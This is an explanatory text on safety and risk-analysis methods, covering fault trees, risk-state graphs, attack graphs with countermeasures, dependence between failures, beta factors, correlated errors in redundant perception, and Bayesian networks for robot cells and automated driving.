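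Separate states for recovery are also useful in cars. In *From Hazard Analysis to Hazard Mitigation Planning*, a car is leaving a tunnel when one of the autopilot's sensors fails. The car can switch to simpler driver assistance or hand control to the driver. The sensor fault counts as mitigated either way, but with driver assistance, a second fault in the lane-keeping software could still lead to a high-speed collision. After the handover, driver assistance can no longer cause that collision. A static fault tree would show both cases as "sensor fault not active". The next version of the model adds a driver who looks away and lets go of the steering wheel, which makes the handover risky too.

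The graph's main drawback is its size. In a driving example from Gleirscher's 2019 slides, five factors lead from an occupied lane to a collision. Without dependencies or mitigations, the graph already has 32 states and 80 arrows and is almost unreadable. If each factor required the one before it and stayed active, only 6 states and 5 arrows would remain. It is usually best to draw a few factors at a time and leave the full graph to software.

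### Countermeasures that protect several branches

The same countermeasure often protects against several dangers, which makes a large diagram hard to draw. In *Risk Assessment Graphs*, Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023) describe meeting this problem in a project for the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research. They drew a graph for each of 21 possible uses of new railway technology. Together the graphs had more than 900 nodes, and the largest had more than 70.

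The graphs deal with cyberattacks, but their structure resembles that of a fault tree. Attack steps lead to the attacker's goal, and the goal leads to one or more consequences. Countermeasures attach to attack steps and make them harder. In a small computer example, restricting physical access raises the resources and knowledge an attacker needs by one point each. The relation is "impedes" rather than strict "prevents", because the attack remains possible. In the railway project, the team added countermeasures until each risk reached the lowest level.

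A countermeasure that protects several branches can appear once, with a line to each branch, or several times. A single node shows that all the branches depend on the same measure, but its lines may cross the whole graph. Unger and colleagues chose whichever was easier to read in each graph, and found that duplicates were sometimes better in the larger ones. When an attack path appeared in more than one graph, they drew it in full at least once and referred to it elsewhere.

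Duplicate nodes need the same name, just as repeated events do in a fault tree. Otherwise, someone removing a countermeasure might delete only one copy, and the graph would still show protection that no longer exists. Some of the project's nodes stood for several countermeasures that were sufficient only in combination, and the names of such nodes should make that clear.

Unger and colleagues considered their graphs much clearer than tables, but they did not test this with other users.

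### When a safety response opens a path to harm

Podder and colleagues developed a method for finding cases where a successful safety response makes a later accident possible. Event trees and bow ties usually treat such a response as the end of the danger. The method uses a Safety Graph, which combines a graph of possible attacks, a fault tree and event trees for the safety responses. All three use the same set of facts about the system, so a step in one can create the conditions for a step in another. Planning software then searches for a sequence of steps that leads to a chosen accident.

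The test case was a simulated chemical plant with 32 faults, each with its own event tree of five or six barriers. The worst fault was a ruptured reactor. The software found no way to reach it when the model contained only attacks and faults, but found one once the model also included the safety responses.

The new path begins with a routine check after a suspected sensor failure, when staff follow the procedure and inspect the control program from a workstation that is normally off the network. Connecting the workstation gives an attacker access that was not available before. An ordinary event tree would count this branch as a success, because the staff do everything correctly and the procedure appears to end in a normal recovery.

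Podder and colleagues recommend isolating the workstation during the check. After they added this measure to the model, the original path no longer worked. Skipping the check also closed the path, but then nobody would inspect the control program.

In RiskStructures terms, this is a mitigation that causes a new factor. *From Hazard Analysis to Hazard Mitigation Planning* points out that a mitigation's harmful effects appear in a risk graph only if the analyst enters them as hazards. For example, the operator may step from the bench into the safeguarded area. A model in which "leave the bench" always means "leave the cell" cannot include that path.

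The method requires the three diagrams to use the same wording for the same facts, and experts have to resolve any differences. It also assumes a fixed outcome for each barrier during a search, so the analyst has to run the search again for other outcomes. The plant model took only 0.8 seconds to solve, but doubling the length of the path made the search take about eight times as long.

### Which diagram to use

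| The analyst's question | Suitable diagram | What it may hide |
|---|---|---|
| Which combinations of faults are enough for an accident? | Static fault tree | Order and recovery |
| Does it matter which fault comes first? | Dynamic fault tree with cut sequences | What happens after the accident |
| Does one failure disable several parts, or can parts fail in a loop? | Dynamic fault tree with functional dependencies | How severe the result is |
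| What can happen after this event if some barriers fail? | Event tree | Shared causes of barrier failures |
| Which barriers protect against this hazard? | Bow tie | Barriers that work for only some causes |
| Can the system return to work safely, and do its mitigations interfere? | Risk-state graph | "Prevents" links, which are missing arrows |
| Which attack steps does each countermeasure make harder? | Risk graph with countermeasure nodes | Reliance on one measure, if its node has duplicates |
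| Can a correct safety response lead to a new danger? | Safety Graph, or a risk-state graph that includes side effects | Side effects that nobody entered |
| How likely is one factor to follow another? | Bayesian network | Loops and recovery, unless the model includes time steps |

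## Calculating risk when factors are not independent

Once the events in a diagram have probabilities, an analyst can use it to calculate risk. Analysts usually multiply the probabilities of events that have to happen together, which is correct only if the events are independent. "Requires", "causes" and "prevents" all mean that the linked events are dependent, so multiplying their probabilities contradicts the diagram. In the welding cell, this mistake changes the probability that at least one danger is active by about a tenth, and the probability that two are active at once by a factor of six.

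### The relations as probabilities

In the 2019 paper, Gleirscher treats risk qualitatively and leaves probabilities to later work, but the strict relations are still easy to express as probabilities. In this table, P(A given B) is the conditional probability Pr[A | B], and A means "factor A is active at a given moment".

| Relation | Strict rule | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A requires B | P(A given not B) = 0 | P(A) ≤ P(B) |
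| A requires at least one of B and C | P(A given neither) = 0 | P(A) ≤ P(B or C) |
| A requires both B and C | P(A given not both) = 0 | P(A) ≤ P(B and C) |
| A causes B | P(B given A) = 1 | P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| A prevents B (two-way exclusion) | P(A and B) = 0 | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) |

"A requires B" and "A causes B" constrain the probabilities in the same way, because both rule out A occurring without B. They differ only in which factor comes first, and a probability for a single moment doesn't include that order. An analyst who needs the order has to record it separately.

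Events that exclude each other are strongly dependent, though people sometimes confuse them with independent events. Learning that A is active lowers the probability of B to zero. Under the weaker, one-way reading of "prevents", P(A and B) may be above zero.

"Requires" gives only an upper bound on an accident's probability. The analyst calculates the probability by multiplying this bound by the chance of an accident when the preconditions hold, which is often a guess. For HC (the operator is close to the welding spot), Gleirscher and Calinescu assume a chance of 20%, but the figure is 5% in Gleirscher's Yap paper. Both figures apply each time the operator leaves while HC is active. Multiplying them by the share of time that HC is active would therefore mix two units, and the analyst also needs to know how often the operator leaves.

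### Three dangers in the welding cell

Suppose that HRW (operator and robot both at the bench) is active for 2% of working time, HS (operator in the safeguarded area) for 5% and HC for 1%. These values are invented. Writing a, b and c for the three probabilities, the formulas under independence are:

- **All three (AND):** abc = 0.00001
- **At least one (OR):** 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c) = 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.0783
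- **At least two:** ab + ac + bc − 2abc = 0.0017 − 0.00002 = 0.00168

The last formula subtracts 2abc because the three products each include the case where all three dangers are active, which should count only once.

However, all three factors depend on the operator's location. In the Yap model, each factor has a guard, a formula that defines when it is active. HRW can be active only when the operator is at the shared bench, HS only when the operator is in the cell or at the welding spot, and HC only when the operator is at the welding spot. A single operator can be in only one of these places at a time, so HRW cannot be active at the same time as HS or HC. HC also appears to be active only when HS is.

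These two facts make multiplication unnecessary. At least one danger is active whenever HRW or HS is active, which has probability 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07. At least two are active exactly when HC is active, because HS is then active too, and this has probability 0.01. Assuming independence slightly overstates the first probability and understates the second by a factor of 5.95.

A harsh collision (RC) requires two active dangers, so the second error affects its calculated frequency. If the chance of a collision while two dangers are active stays the same, that frequency is also about six times too low.

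The average number of active dangers is 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.08, whether or not they are independent. Dependence changes only how often they overlap. With more overlap, there are fewer moments with at least one danger and more with several. An analyst who checks only the average can therefore miss the error caused by wrongly assuming independence.

### Checking that HC lies inside HS

The figure of 0.01 depends on HC lying inside HS. In the 2020 paper by Gleirscher and Calinescu, HC's guard requires both welding and an operator at the welding spot. Gleirscher's guard for HS covers the same location and more activities, including welding, but it also requires the cell to be in its normal safety mode. HC therefore lies inside HS only if the welding condition in HC's guard also requires that mode.

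This could matter after the controller has responded to HS. Suppose the controller has slowed the robot and the welder is still running when the operator walks up to it. HC is then active, but HS's guard is false because the cell has left normal mode.

Gleirscher and colleagues changed the link in their 2022 paper on the cell so that HC "requires the occurrence" of HS, meaning that HS must have happened earlier. The formula for detecting HC allows HS to be in any phase from detection to resumption, so HS may already be mitigated. If HS were mitigated for four tenths of the time HC is active, two dangers would be active together 0.006 of the time and at least one would be active 0.074 of the time. The first figure is still more than three times what it would be if the factors were independent.

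A comment beside this rule in the 2022 listing gives the implication backwards, as "not HC => not HS". This would mean HS is never active without HC, so HS could not be active more often than HC. The invented values of 5% for HS and 1% for HC break that limit, as would any realistic values, because people enter the area more often than they reach the welder.

All of these figures are for dangers that are active at the same time. Gleirscher and Calinescu's rule for RC counts dangers that *have occurred*, so it needs a different calculation. Suppose instead that 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01 are the chances that each danger occurs at some point in a work cycle. HC still implies HS, but HRW no longer excludes either, because the operator can use the bench first and enter the area later. If HRW is independent of the other two, the chance of at least one danger is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.069. The chance of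 at least two is 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.02 = 0.0108, where 0.04 is the chance of HS without HC.

### Bounds when nobody knows the dependence

Sometimes an analyst knows how likely each event is but not how the events are linked. The probabilities still limit the answer. For two events with probabilities a and b, these bounds always hold:

- P(A and B) is at least a + b − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b.
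- P(A or B) is at least the larger of a and b and at most a + b (or 1, if that is more).

The upper limit for "and" is reached when the less likely event happens only together with the other, and the upper limit for "or" is reached when the events never overlap. Adding the probabilities of an OR gate's inputs therefore never underestimates the output's probability, however the inputs depend on each other, but multiplying the probabilities of an AND gate's inputs can.

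For "at least two" of the cell's three dangers, the upper limit is 0.03. Any moment with two active dangers must include HRW or HC, and those two together cannot fill more than 0.02 + 0.01 of the time. Each additional fact about the cell narrows the range:

| What the analyst assumes | At least one active | At least two active |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about dependence | 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 to 0.03 |
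| HRW excludes HS and HC | 0.07 to 0.08 | 0 to 0.01 |
| HRW excludes HS and HC, and HC lies inside HS | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Independence | 0.0783 | 0.00168 |

The independent figures look more precise than the ranges above them only because they assume independence, which the guards contradict. If a decision would be the same at both ends of a range, the analyst can stop there. Otherwise, the range shows which link to investigate further. Here, the exclusion rule reduces the worst case for two dangers from 0.03 to 0.01, so the single-operator assumption is the first to check.

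### Common causes and the beta factor

Safeguards can also depend on each other. In the Yap model, the range finder misses 5% of entries into the cell. Suppose the company adds a second detector that also misses 5%. If their failures are independent, both miss the operator in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of entries. But the same dust, power supply problem, wiring mistake or software fault may cause both to fail.

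The beta-factor model is a simple way to include such common causes. It divides each detector's failures into a share β (beta) that affects both detectors at once and a remainder that is independent. With q for the probability that one detector fails:

P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If a tenth of the failures are shared, the probability that both detectors fail is 0.1 × 0.05 + (0.9 × 0.05)² = 0.005 + 0.002025, or about 0.70%. If all failures are shared, it is 5%, and the second detector does not reduce this probability.

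| Design | Share of failures in common | All detectors miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two detectors | 0 | 0.25% |
| Two detectors | 5% | 0.48% |
| Two detectors | 10% | 0.70% |
| Three detectors | 10% | 0.51% |
| Two detectors | 100% | 5% |

If two detectors share a tenth of their failures, halving the shared part reduces the chance that they all fail slightly more than adding a third detector of the same kind. Adding more of these detectors cannot bring that chance below 0.5%, which is the chance of a shared failure. The money may therefore be better spent on a different type of sensor with its own power supply.

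The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause disables every detector, although in practice it might disable only two out of three. β is also hard to estimate without records of many failures. In a fault tree, the common cause is a repeated event, like the late controller in the tree for RT.

The cell's design contains a common cause, because the controller uses the same range finder to detect both HS and HC. It detects HS when the range finder reads "near" or "close", and HC when the range finder reads "close". While both dangers are present, any reading that misses HS also misses HC. The chance of missing both is therefore the chance of missing HS, not the product of the two separate chances.

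Gleirscher and colleagues label HC's detector "light barrier" in the 2022 listing, but the formula below the label still uses the range finder. Someone who relied on the label would count two independent sensors when there is only one.

### Fault trees that share components

A single β is too coarse when the analyst knows which components two subsystems share. Tolo and Andrews handle this case in their generalised Dynamic and Dependent Tree Theory (D²T²), which starts from a joint probability for each combination of states. For HS and HC in the nested version of the cell, these are 0.01 for both, 0.04 for HS alone, 0 for HC alone and 0.95 for neither. Adding the first two gives back P(HS) = 0.05, and dividing 0.01 by 0.05 gives P(HC given HS) = 0.2.

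Tolo and Andrews define a dependency group as a set of events that depend on each other but on nothing outside the set. The software converts the fault tree into a binary decision diagram and calculates the probability of each path to failure. It multiplies the probabilities of separate groups as usual, but uses the joint probability for events within the same group. Analysts can obtain the joint probabilities from data or from a small model of the group, such as a Markov model, which describes how components fail and return to service.

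Whole branches of a tree can also depend on each other, for example if a standby unit starts only when the main unit has failed. The generalised method replaces each branch with a single equivalent event and gives the pair a joint probability, so the analyst doesn't have to work out how every component in one branch depends on every component in the other.

For separate trees that share components, the method has four steps:

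1. List every combination of states of the shared components.
2. For each combination, calculate the probability that each subsystem fails. With the shared states fixed, the subsystems are independent.
3. Multiply these probabilities within each combination.
4. Weight each product by the probability of its combination, and add the results.

In the event tree example by Tolo and Andrews, the subsystems G0 and K0 share two components, X1 and X2. The probabilities below are invented. X1 fails in 1% of cases, and X2 fails independently in 2%.

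| X1 | X2 | Weight | G0 fails | K0 fails | Weight × both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Failed | 0.0002 | 1 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Failed | Works | 0.0098 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0000098 |
| Works | Failed | 0.0198 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Works | Works | 0.9702 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Subsystem G0 fails with probability 0.0217 and K0 with probability 0.00021. K0 can't fail while G0 works, so the probability that both fail is also 0.00021. Multiplying the two probabilities, as if the failures were independent, would give only 0.0000045, about 46 times too low. It would also assign 98% of K0's failures to cases in which G0 still works.

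The formula that Tolo and Andrews print for the joint probabilities leaves out the weights in step 4 and just adds the products. In this example, the sum would be 1 + 0.001 = 1.001, which cannot be a probability. An implementation based on the printed formula therefore needs to include the weights.

With *n* shared components that either work or fail, the analyst must calculate 2ⁿ combinations, so the method suits systems with a few important shared parts. It only covers shared parts that the analyst has identified. If G0 and K0 also depend on the same cooling fan and nobody has listed it, they are still dependent after X1 and X2 are fixed.

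### Correlated errors in redundant perception

Automated vehicles rely heavily on redundant sensing, so the independence assumption matters greatly for them. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) criticises combining camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a single channel, because mud on the camera lens can then corrupt the combined output. It argues for "redundant and independent" subsystems instead. Separate channels remove that weakness, but they can still produce the same errors as each other.

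In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) studied how often pairs of neural networks err on the same images. They trained small image classifiers on handwritten letters (the EMNIST dataset) and on photographs of animals and machines (CIFAR-10). Some pairs differed in their training data, architecture or starting weights. They measured the correlation between the two networks' errors, ρ (rho), which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if both networks are wrong on exactly the same images.

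The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.74, and statistical tests rejected independence for every type of pair. Training on separate data lowered the correlation noticeably, while using a different architecture or different starting weights hardly changed it.

If two channels each fail with probability *p* and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). For rare failures, ρ therefore has nearly the same effect as β. The table applies this formula to the average error rates and correlations that Gottschalk and colleagues report for pairs of networks with the same architecture and the same method of setting the starting weights.

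| Images | Training data | Each network wrong | Correlation | Both wrong, if independent | Both wrong, at this correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Same | 8.8% | 0.71 | 0.8% | 6.5% |
| Letters | Separate | 10.4% | 0.58 | 1.1% | 6.5% |
| Photographs | Same | 27.7% | 0.73 | 7.7% | 22% |
| Photographs | Separate | 33.9% | 0.66 | 11.5% | 26% |

The separately trained networks were less correlated but also less accurate, so the chance that both were wrong stayed the same for letters and rose for photographs. A design team that looks only at the correlation could mistake separate training for an improvement.

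Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to explain the correlation by the difficulty of the images. This resembles step 2 of the method for shared components, where holding a common cause fixed makes the remaining failures independent. They sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were. Among the most uncertain images, the correlation fell to between 0.23 and 0.45, still too high for the errors to be independent. It was close to 1 among the images on which the networks were most confident. Agreement between two confident networks is therefore weak evidence that either is right. However, networks make few errors on such images, so these estimates may rest on few cases.

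Training the networks to make different errors could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving them different views of three-dimensional digits worked better, although the errors remained correlated. The experiments used small networks and simple images, with no real cameras, radar or lidar. The exact correlations therefore shouldn't be used in a vehicle's safety calculation, but they are a good reason not to assume the correlation is zero.

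Even a slight correlation between subsystems can undermine a safety argument. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that showing directly that a vehicle's perception is safer than a human driver would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. With two independent subsystems, testing each one separately would reduce this to about 52 million. With a correlation of 0.01, the number rises to 36.9 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough would take roughly as much data as testing the whole system directly, so redundancy reduces the data needed only if there is other evidence of independence.

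Physical differences between sensors can provide some of that evidence. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), independence is a reasonable assumption for isolated conditions, such as sunlight that blinds a camera but does not affect the radar's distance measurements. The assumption can fail when software delays or freezes the data before the system combines them. It can also fail when an outside disturbance coincides with wear or a sensor that has drifted out of position. The symptoms may then look like ordinary clutter in the scene, and a detector designed for single faults may miss them. An argument for independence therefore has to cover the sensors' software and mounting as well as their physics.

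Some dependencies affect risk much less. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models a vehicle whose driving policy, which decides how to react, is at least as likely to fail after a perception failure as after a correct detection. With the assumed values, raising the policy's failure rate after perception failures had little effect on accidents, because perception rarely failed and the policy could also fail after a correct detection.

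Suppose, for illustration, that perception fails in 0.1% of hazardous situations and the policy fails in 1% of them, whether or not perception has failed. If the policy instead failed in half of the cases where perception had failed, its overall failure rate would rise only from 1% to about 1.05%. But if an accident happened only when both failed, the same change would raise its probability from 0.001% to 0.05%, a factor of 50. Analysts with limited time should therefore look for dependence first among the inputs of AND gates, where one safeguard is meant to work when another has failed.

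## Using Bayesian networks for uncertain links

Rain makes an automated car more likely to miss a pedestrian, but none of the strict relations fits this link. A missed pedestrian doesn't require rain, because cars also miss people on dry days. Rain doesn't strictly cause the miss either, because the sensors still detect most pedestrians in wet weather. With only strict relations, an engineer must leave the link out or overstate it, while a Bayesian network can include it at its estimated strength.

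### Nodes, arrows and tables

In a Bayesian network, each node is a variable, and each arrow runs from a parent to a child whose probability depends directly on that parent. The arrows must not form a loop. Every node has a conditional probability table, which lists the node's probabilities for each combination of its parents' values. For a node without parents, the table lists only its overall probabilities.

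Missing arrows carry information too. Once the values of a node's parents are known, the node is independent of every other variable that doesn't lie downstream of it. The probability of a complete combination of values is therefore the product of one entry from each table. For rain (R), a missed pedestrian (M) and a slippery road (S), with arrows from R to both of the others:

P(R, M and S) = P(R) × P(M given R) × P(S given R)

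M and S are dependent, because both are more likely in rain, but they need no arrow between them.

This structure greatly reduces the number of probabilities to specify. Twenty yes-or-no variables have 1,048,576 combinations of values, but if no variable has more than three parents, the network needs at most 20 × 8 = 160 probabilities.

### Forwards to the harm, backwards from the evidence

A network for the shared workbench can have just three nodes: a cause (HRW, the operator and robot both at the bench), a safeguard (the robot's stop at the bench) and a harm (RT, the arm touches the operator). Arrows run from HRW and the stop to RT. Suppose HRW occurs in 10% of work cycles and the stop is out of order in 5%, independently of HRW. All values here are invented.

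| HRW | Stop | Share of cycles | Chance of RT | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Works | 0.855 | 0.001 | 0.000855 |
| No | Fails | 0.045 | 0.001 | 0.000045 |
| Yes | Works | 0.095 | 0.01 | 0.00095 |
| Yes | Fails | 0.005 | 0.4 | 0.002 |

The fourth column is RT's probability table. The first two rows allow for contact elsewhere in the cell, where this stop gives no protection.

Reasoning forwards, the engineer adds up the last column and gets a 0.385% chance of contact per cycle. If the stop never failed, the chance would be 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.19%, about half as high.

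The engineer can reason backwards from the evidence that contact has happened. To find the probability of a possible explanation, the engineer adds the products that match it and divides by the total. The chance that the stop had failed is (0.000045 + 0.002) / 0.00385, or 53%, compared with 5% before the evidence. The chance that HRW had occurred rises from 10% to 77%.

Further evidence can change this estimate again. The chance of a failed stop rises to 68% if a camera recording confirms that the operator and robot were both at the bench, and falls back to 5% if it shows that they were not.

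HRW and the failed stop are independent across all cycles but dependent among the cycles that ended in contact. Accident records contain only cycles that ended in contact, so an analyst may find a correlation in them between two conditions that have no effect on each other.

### Strict relations as tables of zeros and ones

With a single parent B, each strict relation sets one entry in A's table to 0 or 1 and leaves the other free.

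When the relations also cover everything that affects A, the table contains only zeros and ones and works like a gate in a fault tree. The next table shows three such cases with two parents, B and C, each followed by a softened version.

| Rule for A | Neither | Only B | Only C | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A requires B and C, which together are enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The same, softened | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
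| B and C each cause A, and nothing else does | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, softened | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| B causes A unless C prevents it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, softened | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The last row repeats the table for RT, with HRW as B and a working stop as C. It also expresses "impedes", because the stop reduces the chance of contact from 0.4 to 0.01 without removing it.

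A probability of 0 rules out a combination entirely, which is a much stronger claim than a small probability. If contact without HRW has probability 0 and then happens anyway, the total in the backward calculation is 0 and the division fails. If the entry is 0.001 instead, the calculation works and the same evidence suggests that contact came about by another route. It makes sense to keep zeros for combinations that physics or a definition excludes.

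HRW and HC (the operator is close to the welding spot) exclude each other, but neither is a natural parent of the other, since neither danger acts on the other. Both depend on where the operator is, so an engineer can add a node for the operator's location, with arrows to HRW, HS (the operator is in the safeguarded area) and HC, and enter the zero probabilities in their tables. The diagram then shows the single-operator assumption, because a second operator would need a second location node.

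### The noisy-OR shortcut

Each additional yes-or-no parent doubles the number of rows in a node's probability table, so a node with ten such parents needs 1,024 rows. There is rarely enough data to cover that many combinations, and few experts could give a considered estimate for each.

The noisy-OR shortcut needs only one number for each parent: the probability that this parent, when active, brings about the child on its own. The child fails to occur only if every active parent fails to bring it about, so with *p* for these numbers:

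P(child) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ), taken over the active parents

Suppose the probabilities that HRW, HS and HC lead to contact are 0.2, 0.05 and 0.3. If only HS and HC are active, the chance of contact is 1 − 0.95 × 0.7 = 33.5%. Another factor, the leak, covers causes outside the model. If the leak is zero, RT strictly requires at least one of the three dangers. If every *p* is 1, the formula gives an ordinary OR gate.

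Noisy-OR assumes that each parent acts on the effect independently. It is wrong for two conditions that are harmless alone but dangerous together, and it cannot represent a safeguard, which lowers the probability of the effect.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) handles large tables differently. It models the surroundings in which an automatic train has to detect obstacles. Splitting or merging a category, such as a type of weather, would mean changing many conditional tables, so the modeller instead enters how common each category is overall and describes the dependencies as functions. Software then calculates the complete network.

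The overall frequencies should be estimated as carefully as the links. In Wiesbrock's example, an image classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test set with nine cats for every dog, 86% with those proportions reversed, and 90.7% with the proportions found in Germany.

### When an arrow is not a cause

Software can learn a network from recorded data, but the arrows it finds may not run from cause to effect. For two variables, P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(B) × P(A given B), so an arrow in either direction fits the data equally well. More variables can rule out some directions, but often not all. If two variables share an unrecorded cause, the software may also draw an arrow between them even if neither causes the other.

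This matters a lot if the engineer wants to predict what a mitigation will do, but not if they only want to predict one recorded variable from another.

Suppose an operator is near the robot in 10% of cycles. The controller slows the robot in 90% of those cycles, and in 10% of the others for unrelated reasons. The chance of contact is zero when nobody is nearby. When an operator is nearby, it is 1% if the robot is moving slowly and 4% if it is moving at full speed.

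| | Robot slow | Robot at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of contact in the recorded cycles | 0.50% | 0.05% |
| Chance of contact if every cycle ran this way | 0.10% | 0.40% |

Slowing the robot in every cycle would cut contacts to a quarter of what they would be at full speed. In the records, however, contact is about ten times as common when the robot is slow, because the controller slows it mostly when someone is there. A network learnt from speed and contact alone would therefore wrongly predict that running the robot faster reduces contacts.

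To predict the effect of a mitigation, the engineer deletes the arrows into the mitigation's node, sets its value and leaves the other nodes' probability tables unchanged. This gives the second row of the table, but only if the remaining arrows are causal and the network includes the operator's position.

Experiments give better evidence for causal arrows because the engineer chooses the conditions. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) recommends test-track experiments to find out what affects each sensor. In its example, the possible factors are another vehicle's sideways offset and orientation, the car's own speed, and rain. In 100 runs that change one condition at a time, only offset and speed seem to affect the detection distance. In 96 runs that cover all 16 combinations of high and low values, orientation also affects it, by an amount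 that depends on speed.

The example uses data simulated from a known formula, and that formula explains the difference. At low speed, the effect of orientation and its interaction with speed cancel exactly. The first design varied orientation only at low speed, so no number of runs could have revealed the effect.

### Rain, friction and three sensors

Werling and colleagues describe the safety method behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. For each hazardous scenario, engineers build a Bayesian network that leads from road and traffic conditions, through sensor and braking errors, to collision speed and injuries. The published numbers are illustrative.

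Rain is one example of why the method needs links between errors. It shortens the distance at which the car detects an obstacle and lengthens the braking distance by lowering the road's friction. Late detection and poor braking therefore tend to coincide, and Werling and colleagues warn that modelling rain and friction separately could underestimate the risk.

The car in their example has separate camera, radar and lidar channels, and brakes if at least two of them detect the obstacle. In 1,000 test encounters, the three channels miss it 0, 1 and 2 times. Zero misses don't prove that a channel is perfect, so Werling and colleagues estimate each probability as (misses + 1) / (trials + 2), which gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the channels are independent, the chance that at least two miss the obstacle is:

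p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

Reaching the same estimate by testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many. A later example in the same paper misprints the three estimates as roughly 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻³. Using the misprinted values would make the combined probability a hundred times too low.

A rain node can change this result far more than a misprint in one table. Suppose each channel misses 10% of obstacles in heavy rain and 0.1% otherwise, and 1% of encounters happen in heavy rain. Each channel then misses about 0.2% of obstacles on average, close to the measured values. If the channels' misses are treated as independent, at least two channels miss in 0.0012% of encounters. With rain as a common parent, the figure is 0.028%, about 24 times as high, and nearly all of these failures happen in heavy rain.

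The framework's main worked example, a network for a vehicle that partly blocks the lane, leaves out both rain and friction. Rain had no effect in the simulated experiment, and braking in the network is fixed at 7 m/s². Werling and colleagues also assume that the system detects extreme weather and hands over to the driver or stops, but this doesn't cover moderate rain. Under their rule, engineers should keep even a weak factor if it affects several redundant channels, so rain would be a natural addition.

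The network includes a continuous detection distance for each channel. A fault tree would need a yes-or-no event, so it would have to count a slightly late detection as a complete failure even if the car still braked enough to make the collision much milder.

Its road and traffic conditions are also linked. Vehicles with a larger sideways offset tend to stick further into the lane. To model this, Werling and colleagues use a copula, a function that describes how variables vary together separately from how each one varies on its own:

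1. Fit a distribution to each variable.
2. Replace each measurement with its percentile in that distribution.
3. Fit the dependence between the percentiles.

They choose a Gaussian copula, which needs one correlation for each pair of variables, such as 0.24 for offset and intrusion. A copula is useful when there are plenty of joint measurements but no clear causal explanation. The Gaussian type has a known weakness in safety work, because it treats values as closer to independent the more extreme they become, even if the real extremes tend to occur together.

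To estimate the risk, software draws a value for each node without parents, then draws the children's values from their tables or formulas, and so on down to the injury. After 100,000 such runs, the chance of an injury at or above the second of three severity levels was 0.0056% per encounter. With one encounter every 50 hours, that is about 1.1 injuries per million hours, roughly ten times the budget for all scenarios together. A sensitivity test identified the car's speed as an important factor, so the engineers in the example limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane.

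### A probability on every edge

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar graph to decide which links a design may contain. It considers a car with two obstacle detectors. One uses machine learning and performs well, but nobody can verify it. The other is a simple lidar detector with proven limits, and it makes the car brake if the first one misses an obstacle. In an earlier design, the simple detector caused unnecessary braking because it reacted to everything in view, including obstacles in neighbouring lanes. Lane information would reduce this braking, but it comes from an unverified machine-learning function.

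In the graph, each node is a function, such as lane detection or planning. Each edge has the probability that a fault in one function passes to the next. The earlier design's fault tree is the special case in which all these probabilities are 1. Three edges matter here:

- f₁: a lane fault reaches the planner.
- f₂: an obstacle fault reaches the planner.
- f₃: a lane fault reaches the simple detector.

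The table gives the chance of a faulty plan, with invented values of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5 for the last row.

| What is faulty | Machine learning only | With the simple detector | Simple detector also uses lane data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane detection | f₁ | f₁ | f₁ |
| Obstacle detection | f₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Both | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ = 0.86 | f₁ = 0.30 | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ = 0.58 |

The first formula in the last row is a noisy-OR with two parents, although Bansal and colleagues don't use the term.

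The new link preserves the original guarantee, which covers faults in obstacle detection alone. It makes the car less safe when both functions fail, but still safer than with machine learning only. Bansal and colleagues leave the probabilities as symbols, and these conclusions hold for any values. The guarantee depends only on whether an entry is zero.

The same test rules out other links. If the simple detector used data from a processing step that also feeds the machine-learning detector, one fault could cause errors in both, and an entry that was zero would become positive. Bansal and colleagues prohibit such links. They also exclude links from later functions back to the simple detector, because those would create a loop.

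The proof depends on Bansal and colleagues' definition of independence, which is that no path of arrows leads from one function to the other. Lane and obstacle detection meet this definition but can still use the same sensor data, so poor data may cause faults in both. If each is faulty 1% of the time, both are faulty 0.01% of the time under statistical independence, but about 0.5% of the time with a correlation of 0.5. The guarantee would still be correct, but the car would be in a situation it doesn't cover about fifty times as often.

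### Estimating cyber risk from AI misuse

According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), published estimates of the risk from advanced AI tend to neglect dependencies between events. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models such dependencies with Bayesian networks for nine kinds of cyberattack. Each network estimates the expected yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attack.

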